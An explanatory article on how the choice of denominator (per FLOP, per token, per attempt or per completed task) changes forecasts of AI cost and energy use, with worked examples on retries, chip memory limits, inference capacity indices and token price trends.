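# How the Choice of Denominator Changes Forecasts of AI Cost and Energy

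## What is an AI efficiency figure divided by?

An AI efficiency figure is a ratio between a resource used and an amount of work done. The numerator may be dollars, joules of electricity or a quantity of computation. The denominator may be a single arithmetic operation inside a chip, a piece of text, an exam question with a correct answer, or a whole job that an AI system has finished. Statements such as "AI gets ten times cheaper every year" are based on these ratios, and people use them to forecast how widely AI will spread, how much electricity it will use and when it will undercut human labour. Readers need to know the denominator to interpret such a statement, because the same models, over the same years, can become far cheaper per piece of text and more expensive per finished job.

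The numerator also needs a clear definition. Dollars can mean the price a customer pays, which includes the provider's profit margin, or the provider's own cost for chips, buildings and power. A figure in joules depends on how much of the data centre the meter covers, while a count of computation does not depend on prices. Some quantities can be either numerator or denominator. Tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, are the denominator in "dollars per token" and the numerator in "tokens per task". This makes it possible to convert one measure into another.

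### From operations to attempts

The smallest unit in common use is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. EU law defines the term slightly more broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page), so storing such a number also counts. FLOP is an amount of computation, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs it. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for an hour performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

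A token is often part of a word. To process each token, a model calculates with its parameters (the numbers set during training). *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) puts the arithmetic at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, for a model that uses all its parameters on every token and for texts that are not too long. Such a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion FLOP per token.

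Turning those operations into money is less direct. A chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory, and one fetch serves a whole batch of users' requests. In Erdil's simplest model, the chip time that a token takes is the larger of two quantities:

chip-seconds per token = max [ size of parameters in bytes ÷ (batch size × memory bandwidth), 2 × number of parameters ÷ FLOP/s ]

The first term is the time for reading memory, and the second is the time for arithmetic. With a large enough batch, arithmetic limits the speed. With smaller batches, reading memory does, and halving the batch doubles the chip time per token even though the number of operations per token stays the same. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the rate Erdil assumes for Nvidia's H100, and can perform up to 10^15 FLOP/s, a million tokens from the 70-billion-parameter model would cost about 8 cents at full use and about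 52 cents at 15% use. "Cost per FLOP" therefore has to mean the cost of each operation the chip actually performs, including idle time, because a figure taken from the chip's specification sheet would be too low.

Customers see only a price list, with different prices for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, $50 per million output tokens and $1 per million cached tokens, which are input tokens whose earlier processing the provider has stored and can reuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists $8, $40 and $0.20 for the same items. The second model is 20% cheaper by input or output price and 80% cheaper by cached price, so how much a customer saves depends on the mix of tokens. For example, a hypothetical job that reads 900,000 cached and 100,000 uncached tokens and writes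 10,000, spread over many short requests, would cost $2.40 at OpenAI's prices and $1.38 at Anthropic's, before any charge for filling the cache. For requests with a long input, OpenAI's prices rise to $20 for input, $75 for output and $2 for cached tokens.

Reasoning models write intermediate working before they answer, and providers bill these hidden reasoning tokens as output. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide contains a sample usage record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens, so the customer would pay for about seven tokens for each visible one. A request can also hit its length limit before any answer appears, in which case the customer still pays for the reasoning.

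The units above the token are pieces of work that somebody might want for their own sake. A benchmark question is one item from a fixed test set and has a checkable answer. The model typically reads it once and replies. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool (such as a program that edits files), reads the result, and repeats this until it submits something or stops. An attempt is one run of a model or agent on one task, whether it succeeds or fails.

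Working in a loop makes agents more expensive than single questions. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that check the repair. In each round, the framework passes the entire history of the run back to the model. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens a round for 50 rounds builds up a history of only 100,000 tokens but reads about 2.5 million in total, because the reading grows with the square of the number of rounds. They found that the tasks took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Input made up most of the cost, even after the discount for caching.

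An attempt is also an inconsistent unit, because its cost varies even for the same model and task. Bai and colleagues gave each model four attempts at each task, and the most expensive attempt cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest. Users can also change the cost of an attempt by adjusting the model's reasoning effort. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench tasks at different effort levels. At the same token prices, the same task cost 3.6 to 6.5 times as much at the highest level as at the lowest. On four of the five tasks, the agent succeeded in at least 98% of runs across all levels, so there were almost no failures that extra spending could have prevented.

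*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) uses a typical set of conventions for pricing an attempt. It multiplies uncached input, cached input and output tokens by their list prices, counts reasoning as output, and treats a run that times out as a failure. It also calculates the cost without the caching discount, and again with a single price for every token. The paper describes this single-price method as the way most earlier work reports savings. The same set of runs therefore has three different costs per attempt.

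### The conversion chain

With these units in place, the measures link up:

cost per completed task = cost per FLOP × FLOP per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Multiplying dollars per FLOP by FLOP per token gives dollars per token, and multiplying that by tokens per attempt gives dollars per attempt. The last step is to divide by the success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. This is the same as multiplying by attempts per success, so the intermediate units all cancel and the result is dollars per success. The same calculation starting with joules per FLOP gives energy per completed task.

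The chain is an identity as long as each link is a ratio of totals over the same set of runs. Total dollars over total FLOP, times total FLOP over total tokens, and so on, equals total dollars over total successes. Forecasters seldom have such data. They tend to take trends in chip costs, token use and success rates from three different sources, each covering its own models and years, so the product may not describe any real system. In a customer's version of the chain, the first link also includes the provider's profit margin, so lower prices caused by a price war look the same as an improvement in hardware.

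### Why the success rate goes underneath

Suppose that every attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before. Let *E* be the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success. The first attempt always takes place. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the agent is back where it started, with *E* attempts still to expect. So

*E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*

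and the expected cost of one success is *c*/*p*. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time needs ten. At a success rate of zero the cost is infinite. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, turned this quotient into a published measure.

*c*/*p* can also be read without assuming retries. If an agent attempts 1,000 different tasks once each, at $1 per attempt, and completes 500, it spends $2 per completed task. That figure holds however the successes came about. Independence matters for the further claim that, with enough attempts, the other 500 tasks would also get done for $2 each, which is often false.

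*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) shows why with a small example. Half the tasks have a 90% chance of success on each attempt and half have a 10% chance, so the overall rate is 50%. One attempt at every task costs 2*c* per completion. Nine-tenths of the failures are hard tasks, so second attempts succeed less often. With up to two attempts, 59% of tasks get done at an average cost of 1.5*c* per task, or about 2.5*c* per completion. Retrying until every task is finished raises the cost to about 5.6*c* per completion, because easy tasks need an average of 1.1 attempts and hard tasks need ten. If every task had a 50% chance, the cost would stay at 2*c* per completion for any number of attempts. The pooled success rate is the same in both cases, so a buyer cannot tell from it which one applies.

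Recorded runs look like the mixed case. Huang used four existing runs of an OpenHands agent on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks to calculate what retrying after failure would have cost. Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the completion rate from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per completion from $0.70 to $1.32. The additional completions from the fourth attempt cost about $10 each, far more than the average. These figures come from reshuffled records, not a live service, and an agent that learned from its failed attempts might do better.

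Repeated attempts do not solve some tasks. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, a Gemini model never fully passed 6 of 25 tasks in eight attempts. An Opus model never passed 8 and always passed 6, so its result did not vary on more than half of the tasks. Changing the model may not help much either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of twenty requests, and every model failed the same 19 chains on all eight attempts. When two models both failed in a chain, they first failed at the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% if the positions of their failures had been independent.

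The formula makes two other assumptions that are easy to miss. One is that failures cost the same as successes. If a success costs *c*ₛ and a failure *c*_f, then the expected cost of one success is

*c*ₛ + *c*_f × (1 − *p*)/*p*

because (1 − *p*)/*p* failures precede each success on average. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of ways to connect agents to their tools, the median failed run read 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run 81,510. At an invented success rate of 50%, a completed task would take about 263,000 input tokens. Someone who looked only at the successful runs and divided by 0.5 would get 163,000. (Medians stand in for means here, so the sums are rough.) The study itself reports cost over completed runs only and gives the completion rate separately, on the ground that an average of failed and successful runs describes neither.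 That is a fair way to compare designs. It is a poor guide to an invoice, since providers charge for failed runs too.

The other assumption is that someone can tell successes from failures. Automatic tests can often do this for code. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random is right one time in four on average, at almost no cost. Erol and colleagues point out that their measure can rank such a model above every competent one. But its answers would be useless to a buyer without the answer key, who could not pick out the right ones.

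### Costs outside the chain

The chain follows computation from the chip to the finished task and leaves out whatever else the task needs. Tools are the most visible omission. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the price of the tokens that the results add, and between 3 cents and $1.92 per 20-minute session for the containers in which an agent runs code. Lecture slides from UT Austin define total cost as the sum of model calls, tools, queueing, human review and rework, and divide it by the number of results that pass a quality check. Erol and colleagues list similar costs that their core results omit, along with the losses that a wrong result can cause, such as a mistaken airline booking. In a July 2026 note on measures of agent ability, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends counting all costs, such as that of an experiment the agent has to run.

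These items can be larger than the chain itself. With checking on every attempt and clean-up after every failure, the fuller formula is

cost per completed task = (tokens + tools + checking) ÷ *p* + clean-up × (1 − *p*)/*p*

In an invented case with no tools or clean-up, each attempt uses $2 of tokens and half the attempts succeed. A person paid $60 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, which adds $15. A completed task therefore costs $34 on average. If tokens became ten times cheaper, it would cost $30.40, about a tenth less. A higher success rate would help far more, because people would have fewer results to check for each completed task.

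### How annual factors combine

An annual factor is the number that multiplies or divides a quantity each year. The links of the chain multiply together, so their annual factors do too. If the cost per operation falls by a factor of 1.4 each year and the number of operations per token halves each year, the cost per token falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. If tokens per attempt also grow 2.8 times a year, the two trends cancel exactly and the cost per attempt stays the same. Attempts become more expensive only if tokens per attempt grow faster than that.

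In an invented three-year example, cost per FLOP falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, FLOP per token falls by a factor of 2, and tokens per attempt rise by a factor of 4. An attempt initially costs $1, and the success rate rises steadily from 50% to 100%.

| Year | Cost of a token (start = 100) | Tokens per attempt (start = 1) | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
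| 0 | 100 | 1 | $1.00 | 50% | $2.00 |
| 1 | 35.7 | 4 | $1.43 | 63% | $2.27 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 16 | $2.04 | 79% | $2.57 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 64 | $2.92 | 100% | $2.92 |

After three years, a token is about 22 times cheaper (2.8 cubed). An attempt uses 64 times as many tokens, so it costs about 2.9 times as much. The success rate has doubled from 50% to 100%, the maximum, but a completed task still costs about 1.5 times what it did. The system could accurately be described as 22 times cheaper per token or about 50% more expensive per completed task.

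The last column of the example also can't be extrapolated directly. Cost per completed task has been growing by about 13% a year, and three more years at that rate would bring it to $4.25. But the success rate has reached 100% and can't rise further. If the other links keep changing at the same rates, cost per completed task will now grow as fast as cost per attempt, 43% a year, and reach $8.50. Extrapolating at 13% gives half that figure because it implies a success rate of 200%.

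The success rate cannot rise above 100%, so how much further it can reduce the cost of a completed task depends on where it starts. If the cost per attempt stays the same, going from 2% to 100% makes completed tasks 50 times cheaper, while going from 90% to 100% makes them only 1.1 times cheaper. A trend that begins when models can barely do a task therefore includes a large gain from rising success rates that cannot continue, and a forecaster should remove that gain before extrapolating. The other links have no such fixed limit, but that doesn't mean they will keep improving at the same pace.

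### Fixed-capability cost, frontier cost and the average bill

Even after the denominator is chosen, "the cost of AI" can mean the cost of different systems over time. Fixed-capability cost is the lowest cost of reaching the same score at each date. Frontier cost is the cost of running the highest-scoring model at each date. The average bill is what users pay for the mix of models and tasks they choose.

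The first two can move in opposite directions on the same data. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) multiplied the tokens that models used on benchmarks by the token prices of the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The paper explains that if computation becomes 10 times cheaper but the next small gain in score takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. The direction of the trend for the best-scoring models is more certain than its speed, because the range is wide and only five to seven models per benchmark ever held a record in the data.

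Fixed-capability cost is defined only once some model can reach the score. METR notes that newer models may reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any cost, and a curve of falling prices does not show that change. Frontier cost reflects the new ability in the sense that somebody pays for it, but the work that the money buys is different every year. The fixed-capability trend is therefore suited to forecasting when AI will undercut people at a job that exists today, and the frontier trend to forecasting what a laboratory or a leading user will spend to have the best model.

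Neither gives the average bill. Gundlach and colleagues come closest when they look at all the models in their data regardless of score, and find that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. But that comparison counts every model equally, however few people use it, so it reflects the budgets of people who test models better than those of people who use them. Users can also choose to stay behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that efficiency is improving fast enough for smaller, cheaper models to match today's frontier quickly. If so, a user whose needs don't change would soon pay less.

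Whether the bill rises or falls depends partly on how many users have unchanged needs. Suppose a firm pays $1 per task this year for the best model. Next year, the same quality costs 15 cents per task and the new best model costs $5. If the firm moves a tenth of its tasks to the new model and keeps the rest at the old quality, its average cost per task falls to about 64 cents. If it moves three-tenths, the average rises to about $1.61. The break-even share is about 17.5%. Benchmarks don't measure the share the firm will actually move, which depends on what its customers want. The total bill also depends on volume. At 64 cents per task, the firm would spend more than before if it found twice as many tasks worth giving to AI.

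## What can cost and energy per FLOP predict?

Cost per FLOP has the best public data of any link in the chain, because chip makers publish the speed of their chips and analysts can estimate what buyers pay. A specification sheet gives the peak speed, which a chip would reach only if all its arithmetic units worked all the time. *Chip Specifications*, a table kept by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. The research group Epoch AI puts the chip's 2025 price at $26,000, so a dollar buys about 76 billion FLOP/s.

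To convert that speed into a cost per operation, we have to assume a lifetime for the chip. If it ran at peak speed without interruption for four years, it would perform 2.5 × 10^23 operations, at about 10 cents per 10^18. At 40% of peak speed, 10^18 operations would cost 26 cents. Neither figure includes servers, buildings or electricity.

A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt equals FLOP per joule. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, which gives about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run it at full power for four years would cost about $2,000, less than a tenth of the chip's price. Cost per FLOP therefore depends mostly on chip prices, and it can fall quickly while energy per FLOP hardly changes.

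Epoch AI measured the price trend by dividing the total peak performance of all AI chips sold each quarter by the total spent on them. From 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard still showed that rate in November 2026. Older forecasts often used about 30% a year, which compounds to a factor of 14 over ten years, compared with a factor of 54 at 49% a year. An older Epoch AI estimate put growth in the energy efficiency of leading chips at about 40% a year.

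The 49% averages very uneven growth. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The average also depends on whose chips people buy. Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and Nvidia's GB300 has 2.3 times. But Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers pay, including Nvidia's large margin. If buyers switched to chips of their own design, measured performance per dollar would rise even if the chips were no better.

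### Sixteen, eight and four bits

A number stored in fewer bits is less exact, but it takes up less memory and a chip can process it faster. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster still. All of these operations are called FLOPs, though a 4-bit multiplication is less precise than a 16-bit one, and some models lose accuracy with it.

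The choice of number format can change a policy argument. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, chips made in 2026 would give the United States 21 times as much AI computing power as China, based on Blackwell's 8-bit speed. Using Blackwell's 4-bit speed raised the estimate to 49 times.

Epoch AI adjusts for number format by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format. The H100 gets almost the same score in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, since 989 × 16 is nearly equal to 1,979 × 8. This convention counts a 4-bit operation as half of an 8-bit one, which is sensible, but how useful a 4-bit operation is depends on the model.

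### From operations to tokens

The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token counts only the parameters a model uses for that token. A dense model, like the earlier example with 70 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Qwen-3.5-397B-A17B, one of the models in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, a guide to the firm's chip benchmark, has 397 billion parameters but uses 17 billion per token, so each token needs about 34 billion FLOP. At 10 cents per 10^18 operations, a million tokens would cost about 1.4 cents with the dense model and 0.34 cents with the Qwen model.

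But the mixture-of-experts model needs more memory. At 8 bits per parameter, it takes up 397 GB, or the memory of five H100s, while the dense model takes up 70 GB. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so a busy server reads most of the 397 GB. The mixture-of-experts model is four times cheaper only if the server has enough simultaneous users to share the cost of that reading.

Long texts add operations that the rule leaves out. Each new token has to be compared with every earlier one, a step called attention. Epoch AI gives the extra arithmetic as

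attention FLOP per token = 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers

where the context is all the text the model has in front of it, and the other terms describe the model's design. For Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model from Meta with 80 layers, 64 heads, and keys and values of 128 numbers each, this comes to 2.6 million FLOP for each token of context. At a context of about 53,000 tokens, attention takes as much arithmetic as the parameters do. At 128,000 tokens, the total is 3.4 times what the simple rule predicts.

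### Why chips with equal FLOP/s serve tokens at different rates

A model can process all its input tokens in parallel, so a single reading of the parameters from memory serves thousands of tokens, and arithmetic limits the speed. It writes output one token at a time and has to read the parameters again for each. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from memory. With the 70-billion-parameter model and one user, reading the parameters takes about 21 milliseconds per output token and the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds, so doubling the chip's FLOP/s would barely change the output speed.

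Batching lets one read of the parameters serve many users, but each user also needs some memory. The chip stores intermediate results for each token of a user's context in the KV cache and reads them back for every new token. For Llama 3.3 70B at 8 bits, 8,000 tokens of context take up about 1.3 GB.

The H200 is a good test of how much this matters because it is an H100 with more and faster memory and the same FLOP/s. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, it has 141 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second, compared with 80 GB and 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100. Suppose the 70 GB model is spread over two chips and each user has 8,000 tokens of context. Two H100s then have room for 68 users, and two H200s have room for 161. Reading the full memory once takes 24 milliseconds on the H100s and 29 on the H200s, and each reading produces one token for every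 user. That comes to about 1,430 tokens a second per H100 and 2,750 per H200, a ratio of 1.9. This calculation ignores communication between chips and assumes perfect use of bandwidth, but Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports a similar gain of up to 1.9 times on Llama 70B.

Epoch AI did a similar calculation for Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Each request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. With *B* simultaneous users, the time to serve them all is the larger of

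1.5 × *B* milliseconds of arithmetic, and 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds of reading memory

The two are equal at about 870 users. The rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 users and about 667,000 with 870. Beyond that, extra users only slow each other down. A GB300 rack has 1.5 times the 4-bit FLOP/s but the same bandwidth, so it would be no faster with 100 users. Longer contexts lower the crossover. With 25,000 input tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 users.

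Real systems fall short of both limits by different amounts. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak bandwidth. A single utilisation figure, such as the 40% assumed earlier, therefore can't describe every workload. After correcting for these shortfalls, all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. On the same chips, each output token therefore costs about 40 times as much with the longer inputs, partly because the chips must process 16 times as much input for each answer.

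The speed customers want also affects the cost per token. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system generated 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 per user. With five requests, it generated 804, or 161 per user. If the system costs the same to run either way, each token costs 61 times as much at the higher speed per user, even though peak FLOP/s per dollar is unchanged.

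### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index intended to replace FLOP/s for comparing chips that run AI models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip can serve and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents. On agent workloads, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100. Capacity also depends on the design of the whole system. A GB300 in a group of 72 connected chips has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same silicon.

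The table compares the GB300 with the H100 in four units. The last column accounts for Nvidia's power ratings (1,400 watts for the GB300 and 700 for the H100) but not for the power used by the rest of the data centre.

| Unit of work | GB300 relative to H100, per chip | Per watt of rated chip power |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit FLOP/s | 2.5× | 1.25× |
| Peak speed × number of bits | 3.8× | 1.9× |
| FLOP/s in each chip's fastest format | 7.6× | 3.8× |
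| Modelled capacity for agent workloads | 25× | 12.5× |

The index is a model, but measurements also show gains far larger than FLOP/s would suggest. SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark replays recorded sessions of coding agents. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the median request in AgentX's first dataset had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. On AgentX, NVIDIA reports that a GB300 system delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an H200 system with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times with Kimi K3. These figures are best cases, reported by the company that sells the systems. Memory probably explains much of the difference between the two models. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, which is enough for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 GB but not for Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 GB even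 at 4 bits each.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all the chips sold so far and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations grew by a factor of 2.6. Over three years, these rates compound to factors of 97 and 18, so a forecaster who used the index would predict 5.5 times as much capacity for agents as one who counted FLOP.

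However, it is a strong assumption that both rates will continue for three more years. Capacity per unit of computation grew by a factor of about 1.8 in that year, largely because Blackwell chips replaced older ones. By the figures above, a GB300 has ten times as much agent capacity per 8-bit FLOP/s as an H100. At the end of 2025, Blackwell chips already made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. If all of them matched the GB300 and all other chips matched the H100, replacing the rest with GB300s would raise capacity per FLOP by a further factor of only about 2.2. Growth beyond that has to come from new generations of chips, which may well provide it, since NVIDIA reports up to 30 times more throughput per megawatt for Vera Rubin than for the GB300 at one fast output speed.

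An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, from May 2026, was lower. It put growth in inference capacity at 3.4 times a year for a fixed model and context length, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for computing power at the time. The calculation assumed that every chip was in a 72-chip rack, so it left out the gain from moving from smaller groups of chips to racks of that size. This may explain part of the difference.

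The growth rate of computing power also depends on the period measured. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in the total stock at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. The 2.6-fold figure covers only the latest year. Over three years, the 3.3-fold rate would multiply the stock by 36 instead of 18.

### Training and algorithmic progress

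Cost per FLOP predicts the cost of training better than the cost of generating output. Training processes huge numbers of tokens in parallel, as a model does when it reads its input, so arithmetic accounts for more of the cost. Epoch AI reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, training costs should grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5. The two figures agree partly because estimates of training cost are calculated from chip prices.

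Predicting what it will cost to train a model of a given ability requires another rate, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. This is algorithmic progress, a fall in FLOP per unit of capability. A widely used estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year. The data ran from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text. (The 3× a year that Gundlach and colleagues estimate is for running models, not training them.)

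A later calculation, on models released from 2023 to 2025, estimated that the training computation needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. It used a series of thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, it fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. The median threshold gave a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave 57, which was rounded to 60.

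The two estimates measure different things. The later one measures how much less computation a developer needs to match what another developer has already done. The later developer can train on the earlier model's answers, which the first developer could not do. The benchmark scores also include the effect of post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and to reason, but the computation count mostly omits those stages. Reasoning models took the tests at their highest effort, so some of the apparent saving in training is offset by extra computation each time the model runs. Newer models may also score higher because their developers trained with these benchmarks in mind.

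The estimate is also sensitive to errors in the sample. Because the method selects the lowest figure at each date, one model whose training computation is underestimated can set the whole trend. The rates at individual thresholds ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. But the result doesn't depend on the two most obvious outliers, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which both used a lot of training computation for their ability. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The author's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The evidence favours a rate well above 3 for catching up, but it hardly narrows down how far above.

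The choice of rate matters to anyone who sets a legal threshold in training computation, because the difference compounds. If a model takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, matching it in three years would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP at 3× a year. At 16× a year, it would take 2.4 × 10^21, less than a hundredth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. That seems implausibly little, and there is good reason to doubt that the faster rate will last three years. Its data cover only about two years, during which developers introduced reasoning training, a one-time change.

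Cheaper training doesn't guarantee cheaper use, either. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and trained it with about a tenth of the computation. The newer model scores higher and uses about 3 billion parameters per token instead of 72 billion. But it cost more to run on the benchmarks, because its price per token was similar and its answers contained many more tokens.

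## How fast is the price per token falling, and what does it leave out?

Providers publish their prices, so the price per token is better documented than most other costs in AI. Most claims about how fast it falls come from two estimates, one from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2024 and one from Epoch AI in 2025. Both track the lowest price per token among models that reach a given test score.

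### The investor's estimate

People still quote a two-year-old estimate from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, that the price per token for a given level of performance fell 10× a year. For this estimate, Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, used old prices from the Internet Archive to find the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In November 2021, only GPT-3 qualified, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, qualified at 6 cents, which is a 1,000-fold fall, or 10× a year. At a score of 83, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price fell by a factor of 62 in about 20 months, or roughly 12× a year.

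Appenzeller warned that developers may have trained their models on MMLU questions, and that the fall in price might slow because it was unclear how much further some of its causes, such as storing numbers in fewer bits, could go. People less often quote the same article's price for o1, OpenAI's best model at the time. It was $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3's price at launch. GPT-6 Astra's is $50. The price of the best model's output tokens therefore changed little across these three dates, though each model could do far more than the one before.

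### Epoch AI's study

Epoch AI published a more systematic study in March 2025, with six benchmarks instead of one. For each trend it first chose a threshold, the score of a model that had beaten all earlier ones on that benchmark. It then went through the models in order of release and kept each one that reached the threshold at a lower price per token than any before it. Finally, it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices:

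log(price) = *a* − *b* × years

A straight line on this scale means that the price falls by the same factor each year. With natural logarithms, that factor is e^*b*, so a slope *b* of 3.7 means that the price falls by a factor of about 40 each year.

That is the result for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. The series behind it has six entries.

| Release | Model | Price per million tokens | Score |
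|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price fell from $6 to 13 cents in eleven weeks in the spring of 2024, then hardly moved for seven months. The rate of 40× a year is an average over a few launches, and it depends on the fit. Using only the first and last prices gives about 27× a year, because the fitted line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. The threshold is also low, since guessing on this four-option exam would score about 25%, only eight points below GPT-4.

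Across all the benchmarks and thresholds, the rate of price decline ranged from 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×. The slowest trend is for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and covers 18 months. The fastest is for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond and covers only seven months and four models. The price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents in that time, a factor of about 60, which the fit converts to a yearly rate of 900×. The last of the four models, Phi 4, scored 53%, the same as GPT-4o, and Epoch AI gives the standard error of its own scores on this benchmark as about 3 points. If Phi 4 had scored one point less, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash would have taken its place, and the same method would give about 150× a year.

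Epoch AI warned that the fastest price falls had all started after January 2024, so it was less clear that they would last. When it used only data from after that date, the median rate of decline rose from 50× to 200× a year. *The AI price collapse has only just begun*, a page by the investor N47, cites both medians. A forecaster who extrapolated the 200× rate for three years would predict that prices fall by a factor of 8 million.

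The two estimates disagree less than they seem to. In Epoch AI's data, the price of GPT-3's level of performance on MMLU falls by about 12× a year, close to Appenzeller's 10×. The higher median comes from harder tests and later dates. Stanford University's AI Index gives another popular figure, a 280-fold fall in two years. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that, in the index, GPT-3.5's level cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Epoch AI's data include the same two prices, so the index's figure is hardly independent confirmation.

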